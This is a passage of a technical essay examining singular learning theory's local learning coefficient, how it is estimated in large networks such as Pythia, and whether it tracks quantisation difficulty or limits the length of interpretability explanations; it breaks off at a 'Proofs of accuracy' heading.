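The first step comes from measuring the tolerance differently, and only the last comes from the additional input. A small difference δ in log-probability produces a divergence proportional to δ², so requiring log-probabilities to agree to within 0.001 is much stricter than requiring a divergence below 0.001. If C behaves like λ′ log(1/ε) for small ε, as Bushnaq asks, then λ′ is twice λ in a regular model even when both cover the same inputs. With ε = 1/N, his bound on the learner's extra error then grows as d log N for d weights, while the true extra error grows as (d/2) log N. The bound is too large because it allows for the worst case on every label.

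Bushnaq's remark can hold if the reference point changes. His V(ε) measures the divergence from the process that generated the labels, while C measures the difference from the network. If no setting of the weights comes closer to the labels than 0.01 bits on average, V(0.001) is zero and its logarithm is infinite, but C can still be finite. Such a comparison mixes the number of bits needed to describe the network with how poorly the network fits the data.

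When describing a model's behaviour, the choice of inputs can matter more than the tolerance. In the example, describing the model's behaviour in training takes 3.8 bits, but that description does not specify what the model does on (1, −1). A guarantee for unusual inputs requires the longer description, and a coefficient measured on the training distribution does not give the length of that description.

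### Low coefficients and complicated functions

Another objection is that a suitable architecture can give almost any function a low coefficient, because the coefficient depends on how the weights determine the function. If so, singular learning theory alone does not imply that learners prefer simple functions.

An example is a model with a single weight w, which ranges from −1 to 2. On the training inputs, the model outputs w³(1 − w). On 1,000 other inputs, it outputs (1 − w³)·T(x), where T is a table of zeros and ones chosen by coin flips. The training target is zero plus noise of unit variance, so w = 0 and w = 1 both fit the mean of the target exactly. At w = 1 the model outputs zero on every input, while at w = 0 it outputs zero on the training inputs and the entries of T on the other 1,000.

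The excess loss is ½w⁶(1 − w)². It behaves like w⁶ near w = 0, where λ is 1/6, and like (1 − w)² near w = 1, where λ is ½. The random table, at w = 0, has the lower coefficient, although it takes about 1,000 bits to write down and the zero function takes almost none. After a million training examples, a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would favour the random table by roughly 80 to 1, and the odds grow as the cube root of the number of examples.

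This example is consistent with Watanabe's theorems. The model is analytic, it can reproduce the target, and the learner's error on new data from the training distribution is as small as the theory predicts. The theorems explain how a model with many weights can avoid overfitting by having a small λ, but not why neural networks trained on natural data end up with small coefficients, or why their answers on unfamiliar inputs are often sensible. Defenders of the theory can accept the example and still maintain that the theory reduces the puzzle of generalisation to questions about the loss and the coefficient.

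The example is artificial, and in real architectures the coefficient may well agree with intuitive simplicity. In the network with two tanh units and four weights, λ is 2/3 for the zero function, 5/4 for a target that needs one unit, and 2 for a typical target that needs both. This is the expected order, but it comes from how tanh units combine. A proof that neural networks prefer simple functions would have to use such facts about the architecture.

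## Can the coefficient be measured in a large network?

Mathematicians know exact coefficients only for small or highly structured networks, so researchers have to estimate the coefficient of a language model. The standard method moves the weights at random near w* and records how much the loss rises on average. Lau and colleagues published it at the AISTATS conference in 2025.

### From a rise in the loss to a coefficient

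The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · [average of L_n(w) over the sampled settings − L_n(w*)],

where L_n is the average loss on n data points. The number β, called the inverse temperature, controls how often the samples include settings with a high loss. The sampler draws settings with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²).

The first term in the exponent makes high-loss settings rare. The second pulls the samples toward w*, more strongly for larger γ. It replaces the small ball in the definition of the coefficient, because a hard boundary would make sampling more difficult.

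If we leave out the tether for now, a single weight with K = w² has density e^(−nβw²). This is a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ), so the loss rises by 1/(2nβ) on average. Multiplying by nβ gives λ̂ = ½, the correct coefficient. If the loss is 100w² instead, the bell curve is ten times narrower, but the average rise in the loss is the same, so λ̂ is again ½. For K = w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4nβ), and λ̂ is ¼.

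If the low-loss volume is exactly c·ε^λ, the average rise in loss is λ/(nβ), so λ̂ equals λ at every inverse temperature. Logarithmic corrections to the volume make λ̂ differ from λ. For the cross u²v², where λ is ½, even a perfect sampler would return 0.31 at nβ = 30 and 0.42 at nβ = 72,000.

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, following Watanabe. At that value, n times the average sampled loss has the same two leading terms as the free energy, n·L_n(w*) and λ log n. Subtracting n·L_n(w*) and dividing by log n gives λ̂. The match is only approximate for a finite data set. With λ = 50 and a million data points, the randomness of the data alone shifts the estimate by about 1.3. The argument also yields the coefficient of the tethered problem rather than λ(w*). Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two are equal under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not proved this or worked out the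 conditions.

To draw the samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The sampler starts at w* and repeatedly changes the weights by

Δw = (η/2)·[−nβ·∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + random noise of variance η,

where η is the step size and ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data. The noise pushes the weights away from w*, while the gradient and the tether pull them back. After enough steps these effects balance, and the loss fluctuates around a steady level. Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training, so the method is feasible for networks with billions of weights.

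### Tests on networks with known coefficients

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the exact global coefficient. They generated networks at random in six size classes, from about a thousand weights to about 100 million, and reported 545 runs, 54 of them in the largest class. The estimates were close to the exact values across the whole range. They were also accurate when the sampler started from weights found by ordinary training instead of the weights that generated the data.

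This is good evidence that sampling can work in very high dimensions, but the conditions were favourable. The networks could reproduce their targets exactly, and Lau and colleagues retuned the sampler for each size class, using smaller step sizes for larger networks and up to 50,000 steps per run. Some runs still failed because the numbers overflowed. The comparison also assumes that the local coefficient at a random solution is close to the global one, which they expect but are not certain of.

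Their tuning advice lists several ways the estimate can go wrong. If the steps are too small or too few, the weights do not spread out fully and the estimate is too low. Even a slow upward slope in the recorded loss can indicate a significant underestimate. Steps that are too large cause numerical errors, which raise the estimate or make the run diverge. If the sampler finds a region with a lower loss than w*, the estimate can be negative. A stronger tether prevents that, but it can also outweigh the effect of the loss.

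*From Global to Local* (2025) uses deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights as a benchmark for samplers. Two variants of SGLD that adapt the step size to each weight, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, estimated the coefficient best. The benchmark also includes a more generic class of solutions, but only for networks with up to about 10,000 weights. Calculating the exact local coefficient of such a solution requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which takes too long for larger networks.

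The estimator did much worse on the two-parameter networks for which Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues calculated exact coefficients. In all the runs that produced a number, the estimate was too low, whichever power the networks applied between layers:

| Layers | Power | Exact λ | Estimate λ̂ | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
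| 2 | 3 | 0.188 | 0.081 | 56.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.150 | 0.093 | 38.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The errors probably arise partly because the sampler did not move far enough. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues ran it for 10,000 steps with η = 10⁻⁵, and noise alone moves a weight by about 0.3 in that time. In the five-layer network, the excess loss grows roughly as the 62nd power of the distance from w*, so it stays below one millionth until the weights have moved by about 0.8. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings for all the networks and acknowledge that the estimator is sensitive to such choices. Better tuning might well reduce the errors, but nobody could tell by how much without knowing the exact values.

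### How the settings affect the estimate

The tether and the temperature can change λ̂ greatly even if the sampling is perfect. Suppose the loss along one direction is a·w², where a measures the steepness. With the tether included, this direction contributes

½ · a / (a + γ/(2nβ))

to λ̂, instead of the ½ it contributes to λ. A direction therefore counts almost fully if a is well above the cut-off γ/(2nβ), and hardly at all if a is well below it.

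For example, a network might have 100 steep directions with a = 100 and 10,000 shallow ones with a = 0.01. All of them curve like a parabola, so λ is 10,100/2 = 5,050. The estimate depends on the settings:

| γ | nβ | Cut-off | λ̂ with perfect sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72,000 | 0.000007 | 5,047 |
| 300 | 72,000 | 0.002 | 4,192 |
| 300 | 30 | 5 | 58 |

Lau and colleagues used the settings in the top row for their larger deep linear networks, with a million data points. Urdshals and colleagues used those in the bottom row for Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). In this example, switching from the top row's settings to the bottom row's lowers the estimate for the same network by a factor of almost 90.

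### The estimates for language models

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the coefficient for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used a sampler with adaptive step sizes and ran four chains per estimate, each for 200 steps, or 100 steps for models with a billion weights or more. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor. The estimates were in the hundreds. They consider these values unrealistic and list them among several "serious problems" with current practice.

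The convergence theorems for SGLD may not apply. They assume conditions such as long chains and steps that shrink over time, and some of their technical conditions do not hold for all neural networks. Chains of 100 steps are also much shorter than the 50,000-step chains that Lau and colleagues used for linear networks with 100 million weights. Adaptive step sizes can speed up sampling, but nobody has shown that they make up for a difference this large in a language model.

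In practice the estimates also depend on the temperature, although in theory β should cancel out. Urdshals and colleagues regard 1/log n as the only principled value of β, but say that it is too small for stable estimation in their settings. This makes sense if n is the number of text sequences in a batch, here 32, because nβ = n/log n is then about 9, which is less than the 30 they used. If n is the number of sequences in the entire training set, 150 million, then n/log n is about eight million, and 30 is far too small. So "1/log n" can refer to very different temperatures, depending on what n counts.

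The low value of nβ may also explain why the estimates are only in the hundreds. Urdshals and colleagues define the loss as an average per token. If their software multiplies this average by nβ = 30, an estimate of 300 means the sampled networks had a loss 10 nats per token higher than the trained one. A network that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of 10.8 nats, so a rise of 10 nats would erase nearly everything the model had learned. Even an estimate of 100 would mean a rise of 3.3 nats, whereas the theory describes the limit in which the rise goes to zero.

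With these settings, the loss would have to rise by about 33,000 nats per token to give an estimate of one million, far more than any language model produces. A network can do worse than guessing uniformly, so the settings don't put an exact upper limit on the estimate. But they would probably give estimates in the hundreds or low thousands even if the true coefficient were in the millions.

### Reading the estimate as a number of bits

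If λ̂ were the true coefficient and λ log n were the whole description length, then λ̂ = 300 and 150 million training sequences would give a length of 300 · log₂(1.5 × 10⁸), or about 8,100 bits. This is roughly one kilobyte, or one bit for every 850,000 weights in the largest model. The exact number of sequences hardly matters, since ten times as many would add only about 1,000 bits.

A kilobyte is too little to describe what a language model can do. A list of 1,000 unrelated ten-digit phone numbers contains about 33,000 bits, so 8,100 bits could not describe a typical network that had memorised such a list. Language models memorise a lot of text, and Urdshals and colleagues remark that memorisation takes up a large fraction of a model's capacity.

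This does not contradict the theorem about two-part codes. The constant that the theorem leaves out could account for most of the message, as it does for a network that stores a program in the signs of its weights. But the calculation also relies on an estimate made at a single temperature. The value of λ̂ at a given nβ is roughly the slope of the description length when the tolerance is about 1/(nβ). Multiplying it by log n assumes that the slope stays the same for another 22 halvings of the tolerance, from 1/30 to 1/150,000,000. In the example with steep and shallow directions, the slope becomes much larger over such a range because the shallow directions begin to contribute. To get a description length from such estimates, one would have to measure λ̂ at many temperatures, add up the slopes, and add the bits needed to reach the first tolerance.

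### Estimating the volume directly

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), by Scherlis and Belrose, also tries to measure the low-loss volume itself at a chosen tolerance. The region it measures contains every setting of the weights that one can reach in a straight line from the trained weights without the outputs diverging from the original network's by more than a cut-off. The negative logarithm of this region's share of weight space is a description length for the network's own behaviour at that tolerance, and it includes the constant that λ leaves out.

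One can estimate the volume by picking random directions and measuring the distance r to the cut-off in each. In d dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of r^d, so directions with a slightly larger r can dominate the average even if they are rare. Suppose that d is 10,000 and that one direction in a million reaches 1% further than the others. Since 1.01^10,000 is about 10⁴³, these rare directions contain almost the entire volume, but a sample of 1,000 directions would almost certainly miss them. The estimated description length would then be about 124 bits too long.

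Scherlis and Belrose call this effect a Jensen gap and identify it as a cause of the significant underestimates of volume in an earlier method by Huang and colleagues. They reduce it with importance sampling, which samples promising directions more often and corrects for the uneven sampling. The method also misses settings that lie around a bend. For example, the equivalent settings of a ReLU unit form a curve, which a straight line soon leaves. Both effects make the estimated volume too small and the estimated description too long, whereas the tether and short chains tend to make λ̂ too low.

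Scherlis and Belrose predict that networks which generalise better will have larger volumes, and that the volume will mostly shrink during training.

### Comparing networks under fixed settings

Most applications of λ̂ do not depend on its absolute value. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time and repeated every run with five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. Researchers often say that these choices regularise a network implicitly, meaning they favour simpler solutions without an explicit penalty. Explicit penalties on large weights also lowered λ̂. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not have been used to tell those runs apart.

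The experiment shows that λ̂ responds to training choices as a measure of complexity should, but not that its values are correct, because the true coefficients of these ResNets are unknown. In 80 training runs of a network with 1.9 million weights on images of handwritten digits, the estimates were all around 1,000. This consistency doesn't show that they are correct either, because a sampler that missed most of the shallow directions could be just as consistent.

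In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) provide a test closer to the theory. They study grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. They derive formulas for the coefficients of networks with one hidden layer of squaring units, trained on addition modulo a prime number. For a typical solution with K hidden units, d inputs and p outputs, the coefficient is K(d + p − 1)/2 if K is not too large. They test this formula at the end of training by checking how the estimates change with K and p, and they find that estimates made during training track the onset of generalisation. Here too, changes in λ̂ matter more than its level.

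Urdshals and colleagues likewise compare only checkpoints of a single model under fixed settings. They assume that the unexplained effect of temperature does not distort the comparison between training steps. That is reasonable if the effect is similar at every checkpoint, but fixed settings do not guarantee that it is. In the table of two-parameter networks, raising the power from 3 to 4 in the two-layer network lowers the exact coefficient from 0.188 to 0.150, but the estimate λ̂, computed with the same settings for both networks, rises from 0.081 to 0.093.

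Training can cause a similar distortion by changing the scale of the weights. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights halve and its outgoing weights double, the loss becomes four times as steep in the incoming weights and a quarter as steep in the outgoing ones. Some directions may then cross the cut-off, although the true coefficient is unchanged. Lau and colleagues found that the estimate stayed constant when they rescaled a small network over eight orders of magnitude, but they had set the sampler's step sizes by hand to compensate.

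A difference in λ̂ between two checkpoints is therefore more convincing if the recorded loss has levelled off in both runs and the same checkpoint has the higher estimate at several values of β and γ. As a further check, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest freezing all but two of a larger network's weights and comparing the estimate for those two with the exact coefficient. Their algorithm can calculate the exact coefficient only if an equivalent polynomial for the loss is available.

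## Does it track how far language models can be compressed?

If one checkpoint of a language model has a larger coefficient than another, its low-loss region shrinks faster as the tolerance tightens, so its weights should take more bits to store. Urdshals and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. They then took Pythia checkpoints from many points in training and damaged them in several ways to test whether those with a higher estimated coefficient, λ̂, were harder to compress.

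### A formula for rounding

Suppose we round every weight to a grid with spacing h. The settings that round to the same grid point form a small cube, or cell, with volume h^d. If the cell that contains w* lies entirely inside the low-loss region, rounding cannot raise the loss by more than ε. A cell can fit only inside a region with at least as much volume, so h^d must be no larger than V(ε). Urdshals and colleagues use this volume condition as a substitute for the requirement that the cell fits. The coarsest grid that meets the condition has h^d = V(ε). Putting ε^λ in place of V(ε) gives d·log(1/h) = λ·log(1/ε). The number of levels per weight, n_q, is proportional to 1/h, so

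bits per weight = log₂ n_q ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

In a regular model, where λ = d/2, each halving of the tolerance adds half a bit per weight. If λ is a tenth as large, each halving adds only 0.05 bits per weight.

The volume condition is necessary for the cell to fit, but not sufficient. For the loss K = u², where a second weight v has no effect, the low-loss region at ε = 0.0001 is a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long. A square with the same area has sides of 0.2, ten times the width of the strip. The volume condition therefore allows 10 levels per weight, but a cell that fits requires 100. Halving the tolerance narrows the strip by a factor of √2, so a grid with equal spacing needs another half bit for each weight, rather than the quarter bit that λ/d = ¼ implies. A sender could avoid the extra bits by using a coarse grid for v and a fine one for u. In a real network, however, the unimportant directions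 usually combine many weights, so a sender who rounds the weights one by one cannot save bits this way.

In another respect, fitting the whole cell is more than we need, because only the rounded setting itself has to lie in the low-loss region. Suppose the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over the cell. For small errors, the loss then rises on average by

h² · tr(H) / 24,

where H is the Hessian and tr(H), its trace, adds up the curvature over all the weights. Setting this equal to ε shows that the number of levels grows like √(tr(H)/ε). Simple rounding therefore needs about half a bit more per weight for each halving of the tolerance, even if λ is far below d/2. Differences between checkpoints depend on the total curvature and on the range the grid has to cover.

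### How many levels Pythia needs

In the experiments, the grid has n_q − 1 equally spaced values from −m to m, including zero, which Urdshals and colleagues count as log₂ n_q bits. They rounded weights beyond m to the nearest end of the grid. For each n_q, they searched for the m that gave the lowest loss after rounding. The critical n_q is the smallest n_q that keeps the rise in the loss within a chosen tolerance, so a checkpoint with a higher critical n_q is harder to compress.

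They applied this procedure to the Pythia models for which they had estimated the coefficient, at checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared to become unstable. They chose a tolerance of 0.5 because the curves of loss against n_q bend sharply at about that point. This is a large increase in loss for a language model, since a rise of 0.5 nats per token lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct next token by 39%.

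Within each model, the critical n_q rose with λ̂, and straight lines fitted the relation with an R² of 0.98 or higher (1 is a perfect fit). However, Urdshals and colleagues excluded some points from the training runs in each fit. They gave no rule for where the straight part of a curve begins or ends, and a range chosen because it looks straight will tend to have a high R². The step-90,000 checkpoints of the 14-million and 70-million models are missing because the quantisation procedure failed on them. Other tolerances gave curves of similar shape.

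The fits were worse with a cruder grid that extended to the model's largest weight, although the critical n_q still increased with λ̂. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that the optimised grid better probes the loss close to w*. Outliers could also explain the difference. If nearly all weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1 but one weight is 2, the cruder grid has to extend 20 times as far, so it needs about 20 times as many levels to keep the same spacing. That increase is unrelated to the coefficient.

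### Factorisation, noise and pruning

Factorisation replaces a large weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength, so one can keep the strongest and drop the rest. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. Keeping 512 patterns takes about 4.2 million numbers, a quarter as many. Urdshals and colleagues factorised the matrices in selected layers and recorded the fraction of the model's parameters that remained when the loss had risen by 0.5. They left out the first and last layers and never selected two adjacent layers.

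This critical fraction mostly increased with λ̂, so later checkpoints tolerated less factorisation. But in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fraction levelled off late in training while λ̂ kept rising. Urdshals and colleagues connect this to the shape of that model's loss curves, which late in training bend only once the loss has risen by 1 to 1.5. In the smallest models, the fraction can vary only a little, because most of their parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, which the procedure does not change.

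They also added random noise to the weights. With relative noise, which scales with each weight's size, the amount a checkpoint could tolerate mostly fell as λ̂ rose, as they expected. With absolute noise, which is the same size for every weight, the relation was more complicated. They think this was probably because the weights grew or shrank during training.

That explanation is plausible, but the result still fits poorly with how λ̂ is estimated. The estimator's tether depends on absolute distance, so absolute noise matches it more closely than relative noise does. A quantisation grid scales with m, so its precision is also relative to the spread of the weights. Yet the clearer correlations came from the relative measures of damage.

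Urdshals and colleagues pruned the model by removing randomly chosen attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in a text. They then retrained it for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate. They did not compare the resulting curves with λ̂ because the curves were too irregular. Retraining also changes the remaining weights, so even smooth curves would have reflected more than the region around w*.

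### How well the measurements match the formula

The formula makes log n_q proportional to λ, so n_q should grow exponentially with λ. Urdshals and colleagues describe n_q as rising linearly, and say that this agrees with the formula. Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over a short range. If n_q grows exponentially and doubles over evenly spaced values of λ̂, the best straight line has an R² of 0.992. If n_q instead grows like the square root of λ̂ while λ̂ triples, the R² is 0.995. An R² of 0.98 is therefore compatible with all three shapes.

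A more serious problem is that the formula gives far fewer bits than even the coarsest grid in the experiment uses. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. With λ̂ = 300 and 6.9 billion weights, that is 4 × 10⁻⁸ bits per weight, or 300 bits for the entire model. The coarsest grid has three values and counts as 2 bits per weight, or 13.8 billion bits in total.

A better estimate of λ would not close the gap, because even the largest possible coefficient, d/2, would give only half a bit per weight at this tolerance. The predicted length also depends on the unit of the loss. A rise of 0.5 nats is 0.72 bits, so if we measure the loss in bits, log₂(1/ε) drops from 1 to 0.47 and the predicted file shrinks by more than half. A real description length cannot depend on the unit. The formula's prediction does because it leaves out the constant in the volume law, which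 would change with the unit and compensate exactly. The constant matters less when ε is tiny, but at a tolerance of half a nat it makes up almost the whole description.

The correlation could therefore come from changes in the constant, with no change in the coefficient. Consider a network of 1,000 weights between −1 and 1, with w* near zero and a loss of a·w² in each weight. Its coefficient is 500 whatever the steepness a. If training makes the loss steeper, perfect sampling with the estimator settings used for Pythia gives these values:

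| Steepness a | True λ | Estimate λ̂ | Levels needed at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 83 | 26 |
| 2 | 500 | 143 | 37 |
| 4 | 500 | 222 | 52 |
| 8 | 500 | 308 | 73 |

A straight line fitted to the last two columns has an R² of 0.99, although the true coefficient never changes. The estimate rises because the tether reduces the contribution of steeper directions less, and the number of levels rises because rounding errors increase the loss more.

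This example is too simple to model Pythia. In it, the tolerable absolute noise would fall steadily as λ̂ rises, but the Pythia results were less orderly. When λ̂ is in the hundreds, the sampler probably also moves too far from w* for a parabola to describe the loss. Still, the example shows that a nearly perfect correlation between λ̂ and the critical n_q does not establish that the coefficient itself has changed.

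Urdshals and colleagues regard the fits as an independent check that λ̂ captures meaningful information about transformers. The experiments support a modest version of that claim, because sampling near w* and rounding the weights are different procedures, and later checkpoints are more fragile by both measures.

### Does the estimate add anything to the training step?

λ̂ rises smoothly during training in all but the smallest models. Urdshals and colleagues also plot the critical n_q against the training step, and the curves look much like those against λ̂. They say this is to be expected, since λ̂ increases with the step. Any other quantity that changes steadily during training, such as the number of tokens seen or the loss, would probably correlate with the critical n_q as well.

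To show that λ̂ adds information beyond the training step, one would need checkpoints where the two predict different compressibility. One could train the same architecture with several random seeds or learning rates and compare the models at the same step. If the models with higher λ̂ also needed more levels, the training step could not explain the difference. The Pythia experiments follow one run of each size and do not include this comparison.

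Urdshals and colleagues excluded two checkpoints that they could not quantise. One of them, the 14-million-parameter model at step 90,000, had an unusually large λ̂, which they attribute to unstable training. This is a slight hint that the estimate and the difficulty of rounding rose together there, but the quantisation procedure could also have failed for an unrelated reason, and two cases are too few to decide.

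### Why later checkpoints may be harder to round

Other researchers have studied the same fragility without using the coefficient. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that adding noise of a fixed size to a model's weights raised its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) more if the model had trained on more tokens. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) also did more damage to models with longer pretraining. These results suggest that the fragility comes from the amount of training data. Two earlier groups, led by Tanishq Kumar and Xu Ouyang, reached a similar conclusion about quantisation.

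Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that these two groups did not separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. The usual cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually over almost the whole run. Some newer models keep it constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end, which lets researchers see the two effects separately.

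SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, was trained this way on about 11 trillion tokens. Its quantisation error rose quickly at first, then stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own model with 160 million parameters and lowered the learning rate at several points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens. The resulting runs ended with similar errors, although the longest used roughly ten times as much data as the shortest.

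They also repeated part of the analysis by Kumar and colleagues and, with the original cosine schedule, likewise found that longer training led to larger quantisation errors. With a constant learning rate followed by a short decay, the error grew more slowly in a model with 70 million parameters and did not grow in one with 160 million. This is strong evidence that the amount of data is not the sole cause, but data is not irrelevant, because the error rose slightly even while the learning rate was constant.

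In Pythia, the learning rate also changed along with λ̂ and the training step. Pythia's developers used a cosine schedule, so the learning rate was falling during nearly all of the checkpoints that Urdshals and colleagues tested. In OLMo2, another family of open models, the quantisation error also grew gradually under a cosine schedule, then rose steeply when the developers lowered the learning rate faster. If the learning rate were an important cause, one would expect the gradual rise seen in Pythia's critical n_q.

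### Curvature as the common cause

A falling learning rate might matter because it lets training settle in steeper parts of the loss landscape, where large steps would overshoot. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the trace of the Hessian during their 160-million-parameter run. The trace stayed roughly stable under a constant learning rate and rose abruptly during the decay, much like the quantisation error. This agrees with the expression for random rounding errors, which makes the rise in loss proportional to the trace.

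Their experiments with different peak learning rates suggest the same thing. Larger learning rates led to smaller quantisation errors, in one case with about the same loss before rounding. Rounding moved the weights of these models farther than those of models trained with smaller learning rates, but the loss landscape around them was flatter, which more than made up for the greater distance. Averaging several checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate also led to a flatter landscape, and after 3-bit quantisation the averaged model had a lower loss than any of the models whose learning rate had decayed.

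Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, explain the damage from fine-tuning similarly. They conclude that lowering the learning rate in pretraining makes the loss sharper, and that a sharper model loses more of its general abilities when fine-tuned. They acknowledge that the standard theory linking learning rate and sharpness comes from simpler forms of training, and that nobody has definitively proved that language models follow it.

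More direct evidence comes from changing the sharpness on purpose. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. This favours settings whose neighbours also have a low loss. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) took a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model already trained on four trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, once with this method and once with the standard one. After 4-bit quantisation, the sharpness-aware version lost 40% less of its benchmark performance than the standard one.

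Both versions started from the same point and trained on the same number of further tokens, so the amount of training cannot explain the difference. In smaller models, Watts and colleagues also compared checkpoints with equal pretraining loss, and those from sharpness-aware training degraded less when fine-tuned. The gap between the methods grew with longer training, because standard training made models more fragile as they saw more data. Sharpness can therefore explain why more data makes models more fragile under one training method but not another.

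None of these researchers measured the local learning coefficient, and their findings do not contradict singular learning theory. A falling learning rate might only make the loss steeper, as in the example with 1,000 weights, and leave the true coefficient unchanged. If training instead makes the loss depend on directions that were previously flat, the coefficient can rise too. The Pythia results do not distinguish between these two changes, and the learning-rate experiments show that the first is realistic.

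Measuring λ̂ on the checkpoints of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues would help separate compressibility from the training step. If λ̂ kept rising through the long phase with a constant learning rate, while the quantisation error stayed level, then much of the correlation in Pythia would come from the training step. If λ̂ stayed level and then rose as the learning rate fell, it would track compressibility better than the step does. λ̂ would still need to be tested against the trace of the Hessian, for instance by checking whether it predicts which of two checkpoints with equal traces is easier to round.

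Even a successful prediction of this kind would apply to only one way of compressing a network. Rounding each weight to its nearest level gives an upper limit on the number of bits needed, and other methods may use fewer. *Quantization and the Bottom of the Loss Landscape*, by Di Carlo, Bernstein and Schwab, adds a term to the loss that pulls weights toward one another, so that they gather around a few shared values before rounding. Its experiments suggest that several quite different compressed settings of the weights lie close to a pretrained network. A checkpoint that performs badly after nearest-value rounding may still have such a setting nearby.

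## Does it limit how short an explanation can be?

A rounded weight file is only one kind of description. Someone who works out what a network does can describe it in words, equations or code, and the result might be far shorter than any file of weights. The argument that the LLC sets a minimum length for such accounts has four steps:

1. A complete explanation lets a reader rebuild the network's behaviour to within a tolerance ε.
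2. It therefore serves as a codeword for the network, in whatever language the writer and reader share.
3. Short codewords are scarce, by Kraft's inequality. One explanation covers only weight settings that behave almost alike, so picking them out takes as many bits as narrowing the weight space down to the low-loss volume V(ε).
4. By the volume law, that takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits plus a constant, so no complete explanation can be shorter.

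Researchers have defended parts of this argument separately. The first two steps are close to a common view of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into algorithms that people can understand. In the AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross describes the field as "compressing explanations of large models". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that we understand a set of observations if we have an explanation that compresses them and lets us reproduce them. They also want explanations to be "runnable", meaning someone could turn them into a working program.

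Urdshals and colleagues come closest to stating the last two steps. They describe λ log n and its correction as the code length "required to communicate a sufficiently good encoding distribution". "Required" suggests a minimum, but their theorem gives only an upper bound and does not concern explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that explanations are "not merely compressions", because a zip file does not generally help anyone understand its contents.

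### What the reader already knows

The third step is true of most networks but can fail for the one we want to explain. The counting inequality allows a fixed code to give very short descriptions to networks in a small part of the weight space, and trained networks occupy a very small part. Human languages are codes of this kind. People had words for addition, sorting and French grammar long before anyone trained a network on them, so "it sorts the list" can be a complete description of a network with millions of weights.

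A reader who has never heard of sorting needs a definition first. This lengthens the explanation by a fixed amount, however small the tolerance, and the same definition works for every other network that sorts. Shared knowledge helps much less with arbitrary facts. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated phone numbers, ordinary vocabulary has no short name for the list.

We don't yet know how much of a network has a short name in human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true. The LLC provides no evidence either way, because it depends on the architecture, the weights and the data, and not on whether people have a word for what the network does, such as "sorting".

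### Explanations that cover less, or more

Many useful explanations are incomplete, and the argument does not apply to them at the original tolerance. If λ is 1,000, accepting an excess loss of 0.1 instead of 0.001 shortens the description by about 6,600 bits. An explanation may also cover only some of the inputs, such as lists of months that a language model has to complete. The coefficient that matters is then the one for those inputs, and it may be much smaller than the coefficient for ordinary text.

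Explaining how a network works can take more bits than explaining only what it outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate values also match at each layer. In the earlier ReLU example, an explanation of the outputs needs only the product of the incoming and outgoing weights, and λ is ½. An explanation that must also match the unit's value needs both weights, which raises λ to 1.

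A faithful explanation of a network's mechanism also reproduces its outputs, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest description of the network's behaviour. But λ log₂(1/ε) is not a lower bound on the length of that description, and the usual local learning coefficient does not measure the extra detail needed to describe the mechanism.

### Proofs of accuracy

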